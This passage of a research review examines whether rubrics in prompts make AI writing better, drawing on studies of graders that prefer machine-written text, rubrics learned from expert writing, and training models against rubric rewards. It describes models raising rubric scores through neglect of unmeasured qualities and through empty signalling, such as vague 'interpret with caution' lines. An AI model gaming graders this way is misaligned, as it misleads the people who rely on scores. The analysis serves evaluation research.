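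Removing conflicts between criteria has better support. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that tension between instructions is an important reason why performance falls as their number grows, and built a tool to score that tension. Conflict can't be the only reason, since Vasileva and Harada's team saw declines with compatible instructions. When two criteria conflict, which one goes unmet depends on the model, so a prompt writer who cares more about one should say so. Vasileva told models to avoid the letter "e" and to include the word "telephone". They included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter.

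Point values might serve the same purpose, but none of these experiments varied them in a writer's prompt, and Zhou and colleagues omitted them from theirs. Stating plainly that certain items are essential seems a reasonable substitute, though these experiments did not test that either.

Evidence on whether the order of criteria matters is mixed. Kutomanov's review describes one study in which models did better when harder constraints came first, and another in which some models favoured early items and others late ones. Vasileva shuffled up to 12 rules and found that position had almost no effect. Putting the hardest or most important criteria first takes no extra effort, but it probably doesn't matter much for a rubric of ordinary length. There is stronger evidence for repeating the criteria at the end of a long conversation. In one experiment that Kutomanov describes, this raised the share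 of requirements met by 22 percentage points, because models had trouble finding instructions scattered over earlier turns.

*AGENTIF* (2025) found that models rarely follow long instructions perfectly and suggests splitting the work into stages, which is common advice. Splitting alone doesn't raise the chance of full success if p, the chance of meeting each criterion, stays the same. At p = 0.95, three stages with nine criteria each give 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.25, the same as one stage with 27. Splitting helps when each stage is checked and only the failed stages are redone. With up to three independent attempts per stage, the chance of full success rises to 0.86, compared with 0.58 for three attempts at the whole task.

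Real gains would be smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In Vasileva's test, taking the best of five attempts gave only about two-fifths of the improvement expected from independent attempts. A later stage can also break something an earlier one got right. Son, Baek and colleagues found in *Multi-Task Inference* that models did no better when given two or three sub-tasks separately, although those models are now old and the tasks were short. Asking for a plan before writing didn't help in Vasileva's test either, but a second pass to check and correct the text let models handle about one more rule. For a long rubric, the most promising approach is therefore to assign criteria to particular sections where possible and check each section before moving on.

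## Whether a higher rubric score means better work

The tests of long lists count how many criteria an output meets, but they don't measure whether meeting them made the output better. Suppose a manager asks for a report on a staff survey, and one criterion is that it discusses the limits of the data. The model could improve the report by stating that few night-shift workers replied and toning down the conclusions about them. But it could also make room for that passage by dropping a recommendation that the manager needed and the rubric doesn't mention. Or it could write that the findings "should be interpreted with caution" without naming any limit, which may satisfy a careless grader.

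If a perfect report is worth 10 points and the rubric covers 6 of them, the possibilities might look like this:

| | Marks given on the criteria (of 6) | Marks deserved on them | Everything else (of 4) | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report without the rubric | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Honest improvement | 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Neglect of what the rubric omits | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Signalling that a criterion is met | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

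The grader's score rises by 2 points in all three cases. An evaluator can detect neglect only by measuring what the rubric leaves out, and signalling only by marking the same criteria again more carefully.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often rubrics lack a relevant item and how often the grading goes wrong when they have one. Three models wrote follow-ups to existing scientific papers, and the original papers' authors criticised them without knowing which model had written which. The researchers then compared these criticisms with the verdicts of a rubric-based grading system. Across three groups of criticisms, the rubrics had a relevant item for 89% to 100%. When they did, the system's verdict matched the author's in 69% to 100% of cases. In the group with the lowest agreement, the verdicts differed for nearly a third of the criticisms that the rubrics covered. Because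 the authors were pointing out faults, the system had presumably given credit that they would have withheld. That group had only 73 criticisms, and the 95% interval for agreement runs from 54% to 83%.

### Graders that prefer the machine's version

Graders may also prefer the wrong text overall. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested this at Meta with published papers they had selected for quality. They removed the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion from a paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and graders. The graders preferred the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. Each grader saw the two versions in both orders, so a preference for whichever came first can't explain the result.

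The grader did worse with a rubric. GPT-5.6 wrote a prompt that generates criteria for the missing section from the rest of the paper, and with these criteria the grader scored the machine's version above the original every time. The criteria tended to list the claims, methods and results that the section should convey. Experts leave most of these out of an introduction and present them later, so their versions lost points for each omission. The models put them in the introduction, producing what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper". In early tests without a length limit, the models wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the originals, which also tended to raise their scores.

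A writer with such a checklist in its prompt would probably produce an even more complete mini-paper. This could happen without anyone trying to game the checklist, because it describes the wrong kind of section.

However, the 63.5% to 84.6% figure is an error rate only if the experts' sections really were better. That is a reasonable assumption for carefully chosen papers, but Li and colleagues did not have people compare the originals and the machine versions blind, so some of the machine versions may have been better.

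*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this was the usual case. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. This is only indirect evidence, because the tasks were not sections of published papers. If Meta's graders were mostly wrong, the problem also affects any prompt that tells a model to revise until its draft is excellent, because a model that rates a mediocre draft above expert work may stop revising too early.

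### Learning criteria from expert writing

Li and colleagues tried to repair the grader by working backwards from the experts' sections. Their method revises the prompt that generates the rubrics, in a loop:

1. A model reads a paper with one section missing and writes a rubric for that section.
2. A grader uses the rubric to score the expert's original and a machine-written replacement.
3. Another model, the optimiser, sees the current prompt, the average gap between the two scores and the cases where the machine won. It revises the prompt to widen the gap in the expert's favour.

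The optimiser's instructions are to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". Because the prompt's length is limited, the optimiser has to merge criteria instead of adding more. After seven rounds, the researchers keep the best prompt.

They did this with only eight papers and checked the result on five others. On those five, the expert's sections went from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76 at the peak. Most of the change came from harsher marking of the machine's sections, whose scores fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' scores rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The new criteria put less weight on coverage and more on whether a section keeps to its own role in the paper, selects its material, and gives precise detail only where it belongs.

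The loop searches for criteria on which the experts win, so their winning proves little by itself. The criteria might just detect human authorship. To check this, Li and colleagues compared human sections of high, medium and low quality with GPT-5.6's, and the human sections scored higher by 1.39, 0.95 and 0.37 points respectively. Criteria that only detected human writing would give about the same lead in each case, so this is decent evidence that the criteria track quality. But even the low-quality human sections beat GPT-5.6's, which is a little suspicious, and the criteria may still partly detect authorship.

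The rubrics also worked with a grader from another company. On the held-out papers, GPT-5.6 scored the experts' sections 1.79 points higher than those of Meta's own model, Muse Spark 1.1. The lead was 1.35 points when Muse Spark was the grader. When the rubric's author could see the missing section, the lead grew to about 2.5 points under both graders. Some of that increase probably comes from criteria that describe that particular text, which is a reason to be cautious about rubrics derived from a reference answer.

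Even with good criteria, a weak grader can score machine-written text above human-written text. The researchers learned separate rubrics for stories and Wikipedia articles, but Qwen3.5-27B still scored the machine's text higher, by 0.55 points on stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia articles. Three stronger graders using the same rubrics scored the human text higher.

### Training against the new rubrics

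Li and colleagues then used the rubrics as rewards to train Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 sections from 561 computer-science papers. After the first round of training, they learned new rubrics that targeted the trained model's remaining faults, trained it again, and learned a third set that they used only for testing. GPT-5.6, which had not graded the training, did the final scoring. A score of 10 means that the section did as well as the expert's:

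| | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The second row is one of the clearest measurements of neglect. Training on the first set of rubrics raised the model's score on that set by 2.9 points, lowered it by 3.4 on the second and left it unchanged on the third. The model now beat the experts on the criteria it had trained on. The fall on the second set probably overstates the damage, because the researchers built that set by searching for criteria on which this model did badly. They built the third set later, against a different version of the model, so it is a fairer test of the first round of training.

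The final Qwen model seems to have improved. It gained 1.2 points on the third set of rubrics, which it never trained on and which the researchers had designed to expose its faults. The researchers rank models by their lowest score on the three sets, and the Qwen model comes out ahead of every other model they tested, with 9.6 to Claude Opus 5.5's 9.4. But Claude's lowest score is on the first set, which the Qwen model had trained on, and the two models tie on the third.

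Nearly every untrained model beats the experts in the second column, which is odd. Rubrics that separate experts from one model may rank other models above the experts, so an expert-aligned rubric learned once probably won't work for all writers.

Shan and Shao describe this kind of exploitation as overfitting. Many rubrics would be reasonable for the same task, and a model that optimises against one of them learns its peculiarities as well as what it shares with the others. Only gains on the shared part are likely to raise the score on a rubric that the writer hasn't seen. Skalnes and colleagues found weak transfer between medical rubrics, which suggests that the shared part can be small.

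In a separate experiment, the model trained to continue stories by respected authors, and its score on the story rubrics rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Li and colleagues also counted features of the text that the rubrics didn't measure well:

| | Human authors | Before training | Trained on rubrics | Trained on rubrics and text features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
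| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubrics doubled the length of the sentences, making them 10 words longer than the authors'. An extra reward for matching the authors' text on features such as sentence length corrected most of this. The rubric score stayed at 8.2, so it didn't seem to reflect the difference. Long sentences aren't necessarily bad, but a program can easily measure their length, and a large shift shows that the writing has changed in ways nobody asked for.

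Wikipedia articles improved much less, from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers attribute this partly to the model that graded the training. GPT-5.6 scored higher than every other model, but it was also the grader in this final test, so its own score may be slightly inflated.

All of this concerns training. A writer that reads a rubric once in its prompt has less opportunity to discover what the grader will let through. Systems that produce several drafts and keep the best-scoring one are somewhere in between. If a grader's score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, then

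share of the apparent gain that is real = σ²(quality) / [σ²(quality) + σ²(error)],

where σ² is the variance among drafts. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.05. The best-scoring of eight drafts will look about 0.10 better than an average draft, and on average it will really be 0.05 better. The formula assumes that the errors are random. If the grader consistently likes something worthless, such as a sentence that announces a limitation without naming one, selection will favour drafts that contain it.

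### Thirty-eight human judgments

In blind comparisons, people preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 on paper sections and by 19 to 1 on stories. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain these results. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for 16 out of 18 runs from about 65% to 99%.

The choice of judges is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues did the judging themselves, and the 18 sections came from their own papers. Authors are well placed to see whether an introduction gets their paper right, but these authors had also developed the rubrics. They disliked the untrained model's sections mainly for being mini-papers full of unnecessary numbers, which the rubrics were built to penalise. Blinding does not help much when judges can recognise that fault. Other experts might care more about whether a newcomer can follow the section,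 for example.

The comparison also included no human originals and no model trained on ordinary rubrics, so the judgments don't show how the trained model compares with either. The writer's task consisted of the paper, the instructions and a target length, and the rubrics were used only for grading. Adding an untrained Qwen with the learned criteria in its prompt would have taken little extra work and directly tested a rubric prompt. The criteria are fairly general, so a user could plausibly write them down once and reuse them.

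### Synthetic answers to statistics questions

Another way to judge writing is to use it for a task and measure the result. Wei, Beckman and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis*, had GPT-4o mini write synthetic student answers. The prompt contained a statistics question, a model solution, the rubric teachers use to mark the question, and a target mark: correct, partially correct or incorrect. The researchers made about 10,000 answers for each of two collections of university-level questions and used them to train RoBERTa, a much smaller model, to mark answers. They then tested RoBERTa on real students' answers that people had marked, so nobody had to grade the synthetic answers for quality.

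ISTUDIO has six questions and marks by experts in statistics education. CLASSIFIES has eight, marked by trained undergraduates. The table gives the share of real answers that RoBERTa marked correctly:

| RoBERTa's training data | ISTUDIO | CLASSIFIES |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers, basic method | 49.8% | 55.6% |
| Synthetic answers, improved method | 80.7% | 68.8% |
| Real answers marked by GPT-4o mini | 79.1% | 67.8% |
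| Real answers marked by people | 86.7% | 83.1% |

The basic method, which is the ordinary use of a rubric in a writer's prompt, worked badly. Some answers did not match the mark the prompt asked for, and the answers were too similar even at a setting that makes the model's choices more random.

In the improved method, GPT-4o mini first broke the rubric into its elements and listed cases that combined some of them, such as an answer that identifies the two variables but doesn't say which explains the other. It then wrote an answer for each case, with a target length drawn at random between 5 and 128 words, and marked the answers again. Accuracy rose by 31 points on ISTUDIO and 13 on CLASSIFIES. The rubric was in the prompt both times, so these gains came from how the model used it, but the design doesn't show how much each change contributed. The approach resembles Triaridis and colleagues'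 method for making web pages more varied.

Wei and colleagues say that rubrics improve synthetic data, but they included the rubric in the prompt for every synthetic condition. The model solution may have contained most of the same information. To isolate the rubric's effect, they would have had to run the same procedure with only the question and solution.

Their measure is more independent than a rubric score, though not completely. The people who marked the real answers had used the same rubrics. In the improved method, RoBERTa was also trained on GPT-4o mini's marks, so its own marks mostly reflected that model's judgment, and on ISTUDIO it was about as accurate as GPT-4o mini itself (79.6%). The measure also tests only whether the synthetic answers are good enough to train a marker. They were, but they apparently didn't read like students' work, since GPTZero, a program that detects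 machine-written text, flagged 95% of a sample of synthetic ISTUDIO answers and 6% of the real ones.

The study separately tested grading by having GPT-4o mini mark real answers with either a rubric or marked examples in its prompt. The rubric beat the examples by about 10 points on the ISTUDIO collection and 8 on CLASSIFIES. On a third collection, ASAP, the rubrics use phrases like "too general" without naming concepts, and there the rubrics did no better than two examples for each mark.

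This half of the study also gives some evidence on signalling. The researchers checked 50 cases from each collection where GPT-4o mini and the human grader gave different marks. They judged that the model's explanation relied on qualities like clarity or style, rather than the rubric, in 46% of the ISTUDIO cases and 76% of the CLASSIFIES ones. Where the marks agreed, the figures were 26% and 38%, but all of those answers were partially correct, so the samples aren't fully comparable. The prompt had told the model to put understanding before precise expression. So a writer that sounds clear could probably get marks it doesn't deserve, even from a grader with a specific rubric and an instruction to put understanding first.

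### Measures that would settle it

The most convincing evidence would be a blind choice by experts who had no part in writing the rubric. They would see two outputs for the same request, one from the rubric prompt and one from a good prompt without it, and say which they would rather use. They shouldn't see the criteria, because they would then grade against them. Including some good human work would show whether the judges can recognise it. Model graders would probably fail this check if they behave like those in Meta's test. If experts truly prefer the rubric version 60% of the time, the experimenter needs about 190 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If they prefer it 70% of the time, about 47 are enough.

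A cheaper test is to score the outputs on a second rubric, which another expert writes before seeing them, and divide the gain on that rubric by the gain on the one the model saw. A ratio near 1 suggests a real improvement, a ratio near 0 suggests that the model merely followed instructions, and a negative ratio means that something else got worse. For Qwen, the ratio on the third rubrics was 0 after the first round of training and about 0.4 after both rounds, with the gain on the first rubrics as the denominator for the latter. If language models write both rubrics, as they did for most of the comparisons in *Writer-R1*, the ratio will be too high.

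Neither test shows how a false gain arose. To check for signalling, a person can take a random sample of the criteria that the model grader passed and look for what in the text satisfies each one. If the person finds nothing for 20 of 100 passes from the rubric prompt, but for only 5 of 100 from the comparison prompt, a good part of the gain is probably false. Measuring length and sentence structure and counting factual errors can reveal some kinds of neglect.

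Where the output has a practical use, success in that use should count for more than any score. Programs can be run against hidden tests, and a manager who has read the survey report can try to answer questions about the staff. For work without such a test, the standard could be whether an employer would accept it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models' work by the standards Epoch applies to its own staff, which they note takes more effort than most benchmarks. The leading models averaged 65%. Researchers could test a rubric prompt the same way, by counting how many more reports a supervisor accepts without changes when the writer has seen the criteria.
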